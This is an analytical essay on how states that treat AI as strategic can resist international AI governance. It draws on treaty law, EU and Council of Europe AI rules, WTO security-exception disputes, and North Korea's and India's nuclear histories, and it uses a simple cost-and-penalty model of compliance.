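# Sovereign override: how states that treat AI as strategic can resist international governance

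## What sovereign override is and when a state can do it

Sovereign override is a state's decision to set aside, leave or refuse an outside constraint because it ranks a strategic interest higher. The constraint may be a treaty, a trade ruling, a lender's condition or a demand backed by sanctions. States can do this because they hold supreme authority within their territory, which is the core meaning of sovereignty given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, and no world government stands above them. Treaties bind the states that consent to them, but when a member stops complying, the other members have to enforce the treaty themselves, through inspections, sanctions, denial of supplies, loss of market access or, at the extreme, force.

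Proposals for international rules on artificial intelligence run into this difficulty early. Many of them concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and several governments regard those models as a source of military and economic power. In *The Sovereignty Question* (2026), Oybek Khodjaev, a former banker and deputy governor of Samarkand Region in Uzbekistan, argues that every scheme for enforcing rules on AI is limited by the will of states that count AI as part of their strategic autonomy. He adds that this conflict will unfold faster than any earlier one of its kind. The precedents he cites are the reforms that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) urged on Uzbekistan in the 1990s, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the exclusion of banks from the SWIFT payment-messaging network, and newer disputes such as China's licensing of rare earth exports in October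 2025.

Precedents of this sort can show that states have defied outside rules before, but not that every scheme must fail. A single treaty that held a determined state to its terms would disprove that broader claim. It is more useful to ask when a state can carry out an override.

Khodjaev's other essays help explain when a state can use sovereign override, and they narrow his thesis a good deal. He treats sovereign override as one of three limits on AI governance. The second is "material predetermination", in which the physical layout of chips, energy and data centres narrows a state's choices before any policy debate begins. The third is "institutional mismatch", in which institutions move more slowly than the technology. He holds that the three limits multiply each other's effects. If each alone left half of a regulator's power to correct mistakes, the three together would leave an eighth.

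But the limits do not all push the same way. In his essay on infrastructure, Khodjaev calls AI sovereignty a legal fiction for most of the world, because most states lack compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. A state in that position can reject a foreign rule on Monday and lose its foreign supplier on Tuesday. In Khodjaev's *The Access List* (2026) he accepts the consequence: the capacity for override follows the concentration of infrastructure. He cites a Federal Reserve comparison that gives the United States about 74 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity, China 14 per cent and the European Union under 5, from a dataset that covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Read this way, the thesis concerns a handful of states. (Khodjaev also applies the phrase to Washington's June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from two American AI models. There a state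 acted on a company at home, where its own rules were unfinished, which is a different thing from defying a constraint that comes from outside.)

### What governments mean by strategic autonomy

Strategic autonomy is a state's ability to decide and act on vital matters without depending on another state's permission or supplies. A government that needs no other state's permission may still lack the supplies to act on its decisions.

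The article *Strategic Autonomy*, in the journal *European Papers*, traces the term to military vocabulary and cites France's 1994 defence white paper as an example. France still uses it in a similar sense. Its national strategic review, the *Revue nationale stratégique 2025*, sets the goal of autonomy of assessment and sovereignty of decision by 2030, meaning that France should find out for itself what is happening and decide for itself how to respond. Under the review, the intelligence services are a main guarantor of both, and are to make full use of AI and support domestic technology industries in fields where strategic autonomy is paramount. The review also accepts dependencies that Europeans pool and control with their partners, so even the French version stops well short of self-sufficiency.

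The European Union took up the term "strategic autonomy" in December 2013, when the European Council of national leaders used it in conclusions on building a European defence industry, as *Strategic Autonomy* also records. The European Parliament's *EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023* defines it as the capacity to act without depending on other countries in strategically important areas, and traces how the debate widened. The debate was mainly about defence until 2016, then shifted to Brexit, the first Trump presidency and a more assertive China, and in 2020 to supply chains. Since 2021 it has covered nearly every EU policy, while officials have used the phrase itself less and turned to related terms such as "open strategic autonomy" and "resilience".

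According to Raja Mohan (2026), in *India's Strategic Autonomy and the Politics of Distance from the West*, Shyam Saran, India's foreign secretary from 2004 to 2006, introduced the phrase "strategic autonomy" to reassure domestic critics that a civil nuclear agreement with the United States would leave Indian policy free. Raja Mohan argues that the phrase has referred to independence from the United States ever since. Indian commentators rarely describe the country's reliance on Russian weapons as a loss of strategic autonomy, and they treat its far deeper reliance on Chinese industrial inputs as an economic weakness. Others in India use the term more broadly. *Reinforcing India's Strategic Autonomy for the New Global Disorder*, from the Indian think tank NatStrat, describes it as the mix of internal decisions and external strategy that best serves the national interest. India's foreign minister,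 S. Jaishankar, took a similar line at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, saying that India would remain independent-minded and might make choices that others did not agree with (Lokmat Times, 2026).

Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI to frustrate all of these ambitions, because middle powers may fall further behind the great powers and the leading powers will still need resources and partners abroad. Brookings (2026), the Washington research institution, reaches a similar conclusion about "AI sovereignty", policymakers' term for control over infrastructure, data and rules within their borders. The research networks and supply chains behind AI are international, and no country can separate from them entirely. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, offers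 a more workable test by asking whether a state can still switch providers, impose conditions and adapt what it buys. On that test, strategic autonomy is a matter of degree, and a state's ability to refuse an outside rule presumably is too.

### Four ways to refuse a rule

One way a state can resist an international rule is to refuse to consent to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had no obligations under it. Other states may still withhold trade or technology from a state that stays out of a treaty, but they cannot accuse it of violating that treaty.

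A state that has already joined a treaty may have a legal way to escape its obligations. Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave, usually after a period of notice. Some contain a security exception, which frees a state from a rule when its security interests are at stake. Using these clauses lets the state argue that it is acting lawfully, but a notice period also gives others time to react.

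Open breach is a third course, in which the state stays in the agreement but openly breaks the rule, perhaps while disputing what the rule means. Other states can already see the breach, so the only uncertainty is whether they will respond. In secret evasion, the state claims to comply and hides what it is doing. Its success depends on verification, the means by which other states check compliance.

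These distinctions affect what counts as evidence for Khodjaev's argument. Secret evasion fits the idea of sovereign override badly, because a government that conceals a programme has judged that it cannot withstand the consequences of discovery, at least not yet. Concealment is therefore some evidence that outside pressure still constrains it. Refusal of consent is ambiguous because states stay out of treaties through indifference or expense as well as strategy, so counting every absentee as an override would exaggerate how common overrides are. The clearest cases are open breaches and announced exits by states that say they are putting security first and then suffer the consequences. A state may also commit several of these acts in turn, evading a rule while it is weak and withdrawing once it has less to fear.

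### The costs of complying and of exclusion

Khodjaev's thesis rests on a condition he states in an interview with the online publication World Geostrategic Insights: international governance works when complying harms a state less than exclusion would, and stops working when the reverse is true. His three examples fit this condition unevenly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than fifty years with four nuclear-armed states outside it, counting North Korea, which left. This suggests that the condition can fail for some states while the treaty continues to hold the rest. Financial sanctions imposed through SWIFT led Russia and China to build parallel systems, which is a good example of states making exclusion less harmful to themselves. The IMF's programmes in the post-Soviet economies are a weaker example, because results that the designers neither predicted nor endorsed don't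 show that a state refused to comply.

A simple inequality makes the condition easier to examine. Let C be the cost of compliance, everything the state gives up by keeping the rule, including the strategic value of what the rule forbids. Let X be the cost of exclusion, what the state loses if others punish it or cut it off. Let p be the chance that they catch it and punish it. A state that weighs only these things complies while

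p × X > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 30, X is 100 and p is 0.5. The expected penalty is 50, which exceeds C, so the state complies. If the state then develops domestic substitutes for the goods its opponents could withhold, X might fall to 50. The expected penalty would drop to 25 and the state would stop complying, even though the rule and the inspections are unchanged. If the state instead comes to value the technology so highly that C rises to 200, even certain punishment at the original level of 100 would be only half of C, so no available penalty would be enough to make it comply.

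Dividing C by X gives the lowest probability of punishment that can keep the state compliant. In the first case it is 0.3. With substitutes it is 0.6, so better verification could still restore compliance. In the last case, where the penalty is 100, it is 2. Since no probability can exceed 1, Khodjaev's limit is absolute only in this case. In the other two, more inspectors or a larger coalition would change the outcome.

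The probability p also depends on two separate events, since other states must detect the violation and then choose to punish it. If they are 90 per cent likely to detect it but only 30 per cent likely to punish what they detect, p is 0.27. With X at 100, the expected penalty is 27, so a state with C at 30 will defy the rule even though others would very likely detect the violation. Punishment also harms the states that impose it, through lost trade and strained alliances, so a powerful or well-connected state can expect some of them to hold back.

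Substitutes also have a cost. Das (2025), in *The sovereignty premium countries pay for financial autonomy*, uses "sovereignty premium" for the economic cost that countries accept to protect themselves against exclusion. Russia has been paying a version of this premium. It expanded its own financial messaging system and settled more of its trade in local currencies after Western governments restricted its access to SWIFT, according to *Geoeconomics & Resource Competition*, a Georgetown University analysis.

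With the same invented numbers, a state with C at 30 can comply at a cost of 30, or defy the rule with substitutes at an expected cost of 25. It should therefore pay a premium of no more than 5 for substitutes if it wants them only for this rule. A state with C at 200 would defy the rule anyway, and substitutes would save it 25. The states with the most reason to invest in independence are therefore those already set on refusal, or those that expect many separate demands and can spread the expense over all of them.

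A state's commitment to strategic autonomy does not by itself determine whether it resists outside pressure. In August 2025 the United States raised its duties on Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. Raja Mohan reports that New Delhi chose to avoid confrontation, negotiated over trade and adjusted its approach to the oil purchases. Adjusting purchases is a smaller concession than ending them, and oil from one supplier matters less than a weapon or a frontier model. Still, a government that routinely invokes strategic autonomy yielded somewhat when the penalty was large and certain.

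For AI, Khodjaev expects unfavourable values on both sides of the inequality. In the World Geostrategic Insights interview, he says that no international body has the independent technical capacity to verify compliance, which keeps p low, and that for most states the sovereignty cost of letting outsiders evaluate their systems is prohibitive, which makes C high. He predicts a thin layer of principles that everyone can sign, thicker agreements among states with aligned interests, and a lasting group of states that do not comply. Both premises could change, because states can build verification capacity and C depends a good deal on what inspectors ask to see. Khodjaev also thinks that if treaties failed, AI would still be constrained by insurers, courts, the agencies that govern adjacent infrastructure, and states managing their own dependence.

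### Do penalties explain compliance?

The inequality assumes that states comply because they fear punishment. Scholars of international law have disputed this explanation, but few of them doubt that states usually keep their agreements. Simmons (1998), reviewing the theories, notes that even major realists, who see world politics as a contest for power, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread.

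Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. They attribute most failures to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the slow pace of social and economic change. For example, a state that cannot measure its factories' emissions can miss an emissions target even if its government intends to meet it. In such cases, clearer rules, technical help and regular reporting improve compliance more than sanctions, which have little effect. Scholars call this the managerial view.

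Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accept that states comply with their treaties, but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to write. If they mostly write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary. The important measure is a treaty's depth, the difference between what it requires and what its members would have done without it. They also found that the expectation of punishment helped to sustain some Soviet–American arms control agreements that had no formal provisions for it, because each superpower knew that the other could answer a dramatic violation in kind.

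The managerial evidence comes mostly from treaties where C is small, so that almost any expected penalty, even none, is enough to secure compliance. It is little guide to treaties where C is large. In AI, an agreement to publish safety reports would take a leading state some staff time and perhaps cause it some embarrassment. If it agreed to stop training more capable models, it would have to give up whatever it hoped to gain from them. Good compliance with the reporting agreement would therefore be no reason to expect good compliance with the halt.

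Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are more convincing about the states that concern Khodjaev, because ambiguity and incapacity do not explain why a government that understands a rule and can follow it chooses not to. But their point about selection also weakens Khodjaev's argument. A government that considered a forbidden programme but dropped it because of the likely penalties may leave no public trace, so a list of precedents drawn from open confrontations will make outside pressure look weaker than it is.

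### Who decides that a technology is strategic?

C is partly a political choice. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term securitisation for the process in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and, if their audience accepts this, gain permission for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Leaders can also reverse the process by returning the issue to normal bargaining. On this view, governments apply the label "strategic" and can also remove it.

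The history of strategic autonomy partly supports the objection. The European Union applied the phrase to nearly all its policies and then used it less. According to Raja Mohan, India worries about dependence on one great power but says little about dependence on two others. In AI policy, Belli complains that governments increasingly invoke sovereignty for measures that have little to do with autonomy, such as "sovereign" clouds that still depend on foreign providers. Asmolov (2026) goes further in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, analysing "AI sovereignty" as an idea that authoritarian regimes may use to influence how the world governs AI.

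If the label "strategic" is a choice, Khodjaev's thesis risks being circular. It predicts that states will override rules on technologies that are strategic to them, but if a state gives way, a defender can always reply that the technology was not really strategic. To avoid this, an observer has to judge how much the state values the technology before the confrontation, based on what the state has already sacrificed for it rather than on speeches. The sovereignty premium is one possible measure. If a government has spent heavily on substitutes for years, or has already accepted sanctions for the sake of a programme, that is evidence about C that a white paper cannot provide.

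Although the label is a choice, a state cannot drop it without consequences. A government that has told its voters and generals that national survival depends on AI will lose support at home if it trades AI away, and this raises C even if the original claim was exaggerated. The inequality leaves out such domestic politics because it treats the state as a single actor with one set of costs. In practice, the ministry that wants a programme is seldom the one that would lose foreign markets over it. Outside pressure may strengthen the exporters who would lose those markets, but it may also rally the public behind the ministry.

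A second omission, which matters more for AI, is that a state may fear the technology itself. A rule against a dangerous technology protects its members as well as restricting them. In the earlier example, a forbidden technology was worth 200 to the state. If its leaders fear an accident or a loss of control, they might reckon that keeping the rule spares them expected harm worth 120. If holding rivals to the same rule is worth another 60, complying leaves the state only 20 worse off before any penalty. The expected penalty of 25, which was too weak to deter the state before, is now enough.

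The 60 applies only if the state trusts that its rivals are complying. If it suspects them of cheating, C goes back up to 80, and with X at 50 even certain punishment would not keep it to the rule. Verification therefore both makes the state's own cheating riskier and lowers what the state gives up by keeping the rule.

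## Legal ways out: security exceptions and North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty

A government that finds a rule too restrictive can often escape it legally. It can keep an activity out of the text during negotiations, invoke a clause that puts security first, or give notice and leave. Using a legal route mostly changes the penalties a state expects. Other governments find it harder to justify punishing a state that has a respectable legal argument, so the chance of punishment (p) falls. Fewer governments are likely to join in, so the loss from exclusion (X) may fall too.

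### How treaties bind states

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a United Nations treaty with 119 parties, contains most of the law on joining and leaving treaties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law that binds every state. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it.

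A state that has consented to a treaty cannot simply leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out the rules on withdrawal, which come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 54 allows a party to withdraw on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may withdraw, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so.

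In August 1997, after a UN human rights body criticised its record, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretariat replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed, and the committee that supervises the covenant took the same view. North Korea resumed filing reports in 2000. It gave up little by doing so, because the committee can criticise governments but not penalise them.

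Article 62 offers a narrower way out, for a fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. Finke finds it hard to predict what would meet this test in an AI treaty, but suggests it would likely be met if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

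A state that tried to leave an AI treaty by pleading a change of circumstances would probably fail in court. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use that plea to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube. Hungary had pointed, among other things, to advances in environmental knowledge, but the court found that these were not completely unforeseen. Governments will negotiate limits on AI because they expect the technology to advance quickly, and they will know which states have stayed out. A state that wants a legal way out therefore needs to have it written into the treaty.

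### Leaving defence out of the EU's AI Act

European Union law binds member states more tightly than almost any treaty, because national judges apply it and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on its meaning. Even so, member states kept military AI out of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. Article 2(3) leaves their powers over national security untouched, whatever kind of body carries out the work for them. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by private contractors or armed forces. The exclusion also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the Union only for those purposes.

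*Recital 24* in the preamble to the EU AI Act bases the defence exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and on the special character of defence policy, which international law governs. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* revised several parts of the Act's Article 2 but did not change paragraph 3, which contains the exclusion.

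To see how far the exclusion reaches, suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it across Europe. The company also uses the model to build a system that ranks job applicants, and sells that system to employers. An army then buys the model and adapts it to sort drone footage.

The company still has its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The military exclusion refers only to "AI systems", while the article's opening list also covers providers of general-purpose models. Two research exclusions in the same article refer to both systems and models, which suggests that the drafters knew how to exempt a model. The wording leaves some room for argument, but a company could hardly drop its paperwork for every commercial customer because one customer is a military.

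The system that ranks applicants also remains covered by the Act. It counts as high-risk, and the 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. The army's footage sorter falls outside the Act because, under Recital 24, the Act does not apply when an army uses a civilian product for defence, whether or not it modifies the product.

If the army later lends the sorter to the police to look for suspects, the exemption ends, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. The police would have to make sure that the system complied with the Act. If the company had marketed the sorter to both the army and the police from the start, the company would have to meet the Act's requirements for it, though the Act still would not restrict how the army used it.

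So a firm cannot exempt a commercial model from the Act by selling it to a military. The larger gap is that the duties on general-purpose models begin only when a provider places a model on the market. A defence ministry that trained a frontier model in its own data centre and kept it there would have no such duties, however capable the model was.

### What EU judges make of security claims

Governments have tried to interpret the national security exemption broadly in other fields, and the Court of Justice has resisted. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it considered French and Belgian laws that required telecommunications companies to keep data on all their customers' calls and movements. Several governments argued that the laws fell outside EU law because they served national security. The judges accepted that each state defines its own security interests, but held that a security purpose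 does not by itself exempt a national law from EU law.

Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU law does not cover security measures a government carries out without involving any private company. If a measure places duties on companies in a field that EU law touches, the Court can review it. In the data case, the judges allowed blanket retention only against a serious threat that was genuine and either present or foreseeable, for a limited time and under independent review.

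France came close to an override in response. Its government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to disregard the ruling as an overreach of the Union's powers. The court declined in April 2021, but it found the terrorist threat serious enough to justify keeping the data and told the government to reassess that threat regularly. The French state kept most of what it wanted but had to accept that judges could examine its reasons.

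The AI Act's exclusion is worded more broadly than this case law, since it applies whatever type of entity does the work. On Verfassungsblog, an online forum for constitutional lawyers, Vogiatzoglou suggests that a future ruling could bring the Act back into line with the case law. National security is also hard to distinguish from public security, which remains under EU law. In the example, the army's footage sorter would probably be safe from review, but a law forcing the company to hand its users' conversations to an intelligence service would not be.

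### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, went further in leaving defence out of its framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Members must apply the convention's principles to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures".

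Article 3(2) allows a state not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law, human rights obligations and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, without that condition. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that the drafters took the defence wording from the organisation's founding statute, and that other international law still applies to military AI. The convention still covers the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

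The convention would not cover the army's use of the same company's footage sorter, but it would cover a city council that used the recruitment system to choose its staff. Whether a private employer had to follow the same principles would depend on its government's declaration. Norway and the EU have said they will apply the principles to private companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

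Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) treats the security clause as a blanket exemption and warns that the convention's unclear scope makes the law less predictable. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, pointed out that because of the carve-out, the convention would not affect Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. Israel has signed the convention. The word "blanket" fits the defence clause better than the security clause, which comes with a condition. But the convention has no court of its own to decide whether a government has met that condition.

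The convention does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). China took no part in the talks. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the text, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that none of them were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

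Both texts fit Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about shallow treaties. Governments excluded the uses of AI that they would have fought over, so good compliance with the rest would be little evidence of how they would treat limits on military AI. The exclusions are a rough measure of what governments value, because governments agreed on them before any confrontation. But the Council of Europe has kept out of defence since 1949, and its negotiators may have copied the old phrase without thinking much about frontier models.

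### Who judges a security exception

An exclusion defines in advance which activities a rule does not cover. Under a security exception, the rule still covers the activity, but the state claims the right to depart from it in a particular case, and someone then has to decide whether that claim is valid.

The best-known clause of this kind is Article XXI of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Members may also withhold sensitive information and carry out their duties to the UN on peace and security. Chips and servers are goods, so restrictions on trade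 in them can raise the question of whether Article XXI applies.

Lawyers have argued for decades over the words "which it considers". If those words apply to the whole clause, a government need only say it sees an emergency, and no tribunal may ask whether there is one. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. On the other reading, a government decides what is necessary, but a tribunal can check whether a war or emergency exists.

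Members avoided a ruling on the article for more than seventy years. In 1975 Sweden relied on it to limit shoe imports, arguing that it needed a shoe industry in case of war. Other members were sceptical, and Sweden dropped most of the quotas in 1977. When Nicaragua challenged the American trade embargo of 1985, the United States accepted a panel of judges only on condition that the panel did not examine its security claim.

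The first ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods travelling through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review the matter, and the United States, though not a party to the dispute, agreed. The panel rejected this argument, holding that the existence of an emergency is a matter of fact that a panel can decide. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and said that ordinary political and economic quarrels would not be enough.

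Russia still won. The panel found that relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. It let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided that Russia did so in good faith and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to those interests. Neither side appealed. Russia could easily accept that judges may review security claims, because the judges had upheld its own.

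The American cases were a harder test. In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, saying that cheap imports were weakening industries its armed forces depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought complaints. In December 2022 the panels held that the duties broke American commitments and that Article XXI did not excuse them. The United States had pointed to a worldwide glut of steel, but the panels did not consider this an emergency in international relations, which requires critical or serious tensions.

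The United States rejected the rulings, repeating its position that no WTO panel may review a member's security decisions, and appealed in January 2023. The WTO's Appellate Body had no judges to hear the appeal, because the United States had been blocking new appointments since 2017 and the last judge's term had ended in November 2020. Under WTO rules, a panel's report is not binding while an appeal is pending, and this appeal cannot end until the members appoint judges. The duties stayed in place, and in 2025 the United States raised them to 50 per cent for most countries.

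An earlier dispute over steel ended differently. In 2002 President George W. Bush put duties on imported steel to give American producers time to recover. The Appellate Body ruled against the duties in November 2003, the EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the duties in December. The United States was no weaker in 2018 than in 2002, but by the time of the later rulings it had disabled the Appellate Body, so an appeal was enough to stop a ruling from becoming binding and to stop other members from winning permission to retaliate. It also now defended its duties on grounds of security rather than economic hardship. The comparison suggests that a powerful state may obey a working tribunal but defy one it has disabled. It is an imperfect comparison, because Bush's duties were temporary anyway and were hurting American manufacturers that used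 steel.

The rulings also suggest that judges can tell real security claims from convenient ones. The panels accepted the claim of a state in an armed conflict and rejected that of the United States, whose steel industry was in trouble. They failed at the second step, punishment. In terms of the inequality, everyone could see the American breach, but the chance of a lawful penalty had fallen to almost nothing.

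### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also lets a state decide for itself whether it has grounds to leave. Under Article X, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events were, but nobody has to approve its reasons.

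North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Samples taken by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, citing American and South Korean military exercises and what it called the agency's bias.

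North Korea suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States in New York. Further negotiations, and a serious risk of war in 1994, led North Korea to agree that October to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The threat to leave had brought it direct talks with Washington and substantial aid. The resulting deal also kept the plutonium programme frozen under inspection for eight years, a better result than its critics usually acknowledge.

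The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of a secret effort to enrich uranium and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day because, by its count, it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

Lawyers still disagree about whether North Korea legally left the treaty. Article X has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal and resuming it ten years later, so critics argue that North Korea had to give a new one. They add that it did not properly notify every party, and that a state should not be able to escape a treaty it is already breaking. But the timing objection matters only for the first three months, because the notice period would have ended in April 2003 even if North Korea had given a new notice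 that January. The argument about earlier breaches appeals to fairness but has less support in law, because Article X does not make compliance a condition of withdrawal.

The other members of the treaty have preferred not to decide whether North Korea has left. At their 2003 meeting, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate in his custody to avoid treating the country as either a member or a non-member. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but the Security Council's language has been less clear. In Resolution 1718, the Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which suggests that the withdrawal had not taken effect, and also that it return to the treaty, which suggests that it had.

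The Council adopted that resolution on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries, and ordered states to freeze the assets of people and companies behind the weapons programmes. These measures rested on the UN Charter rather than the NPT. The Charter binds North Korea as a UN member and has no withdrawal clause, so North Korea could leave the NPT and still face a legal order to give up its weapons.

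North Korea ignored the order. By September 2017 it had carried out six nuclear tests, while the UN Security Council, with Russian and Chinese votes, banned most of its exports and capped its oil imports. The government probably believed the weapons protected its survival, and no penalty the Council was willing to impose outweighed that. North Korea was also unusually hard to punish because it was already poor and isolated, and China, its main trading partner, did not want it to collapse.

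North Korea later became less likely to be punished because it had become useful to Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council. Its legal arguments had little to do with the change. Russia had been buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and on 28 March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April. The sanctions remain legally binding, and in October 2024 eleven governments set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate and Russia does not accept its findings.

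North Korea is good evidence that Khodjaev's thesis holds for a single determined state, but weaker evidence about treaties in general, because it is the only party that has ever announced its withdrawal from the NPT. About 190 parties have stayed.

### Why governments put exits in treaties

North Korea hid plutonium while it was a member of the nuclear treaty and used the withdrawal clause after inspectors had caught it, which can make such clauses look like defects. In 2009, the Security Council tried to limit the benefit of doing this by affirming in Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. States can still withdraw, but it is harder for them to escape responsibility for earlier violations by doing so.

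The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argues in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that states join demanding treaties partly because they can leave. He counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945. He compares an exit clause to insurance, because a government unsure how a treaty will turn out can accept deeper commitments if it can limit its losses. The threat of leaving can also give a dissatisfied member more influence over the others, as North Korea found in 1993. *Exit, No Exit*, a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, likewise treats withdrawal terms as an incentive to join.

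Invented numbers help to show when the argument works. Suppose a state expects to gain 20 from a treaty if conditions stay as they are, which is 90 per cent likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that a rival outside the treaty pulls ahead, in which case keeping to the rules would cost the state 300. If it can never leave, its expected result from joining is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12

so it stays out. If it can leave and limit its loss to 50 during the notice period, the result becomes

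0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13

and it joins. The other members then have its cooperation nine times out of ten instead of never.

Helfer's argument applies only when the possible loss is large enough to keep a state from joining without an exit. If the worst loss in the example were 100 instead of 300, the state would expect to gain 8 even without an exit, and would join anyway. An exit clause would then let it leave later without giving the other members anything in return. With these odds, the state would refuse a treaty without an exit only if the worst loss were more than 180. Exits are therefore most useful in treaties about technologies that governments consider vital, which are also the treaties where a departure does the most damage. Anyone who wants an AI treaty without an exit has to explain why the leading states would sign it.

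The history of the NPT mostly supports Helfer. Italy and West Germany, both capable of building nuclear weapons, were among the states that opposed a treaty of unlimited length. The final treaty ran for 25 years and included a right of withdrawal, which its drafters adapted from the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty. By 1995 the members trusted the treaty enough to extend it indefinitely, and they kept the right to leave. No one can know how many states would have joined without that right. Nearly every state has joined the UN Charter, which has no exit clause, but its strongest members got a veto, which protected them better than a right to leave would have.

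Strong states also withdraw from treaties, and often face milder consequences. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia did not punish the United States, and the two countries signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads the following May. The withdrawal clause was much like the NPT's, but the United States had not been caught cheating, and few governments could penalise it.

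The length of the notice period matters if other states can use the time. Finke suggests four months for an AI treaty and places that at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements with notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so the NPT's three months is shorter than most. A longer period might have helped a little in 2003. But North Korea did not test a weapon until October 2006, three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal, and the other parties could not agree on a response in that time.

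## India and South Korea: nuclear programmes under outside pressure

India and South Korea had more to lose from punishment in the 1970s than isolated North Korea did later. Both had hostile neighbours and ambitious plans for nuclear power, and relied on Canada and the United States for reactors. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, lived under an embargo for decades and kept its weapons. American diplomats asked South Korea to give up the plant it needed to make plutonium, and about five months later it did.

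### India refuses the treaty and tests a device

India took part in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it in 1968. Under the treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear powers. This included China but not India, which called the rule discriminatory. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. Indian officials asked the existing nuclear powers for a guarantee of protection but got none they thought they could rely on.

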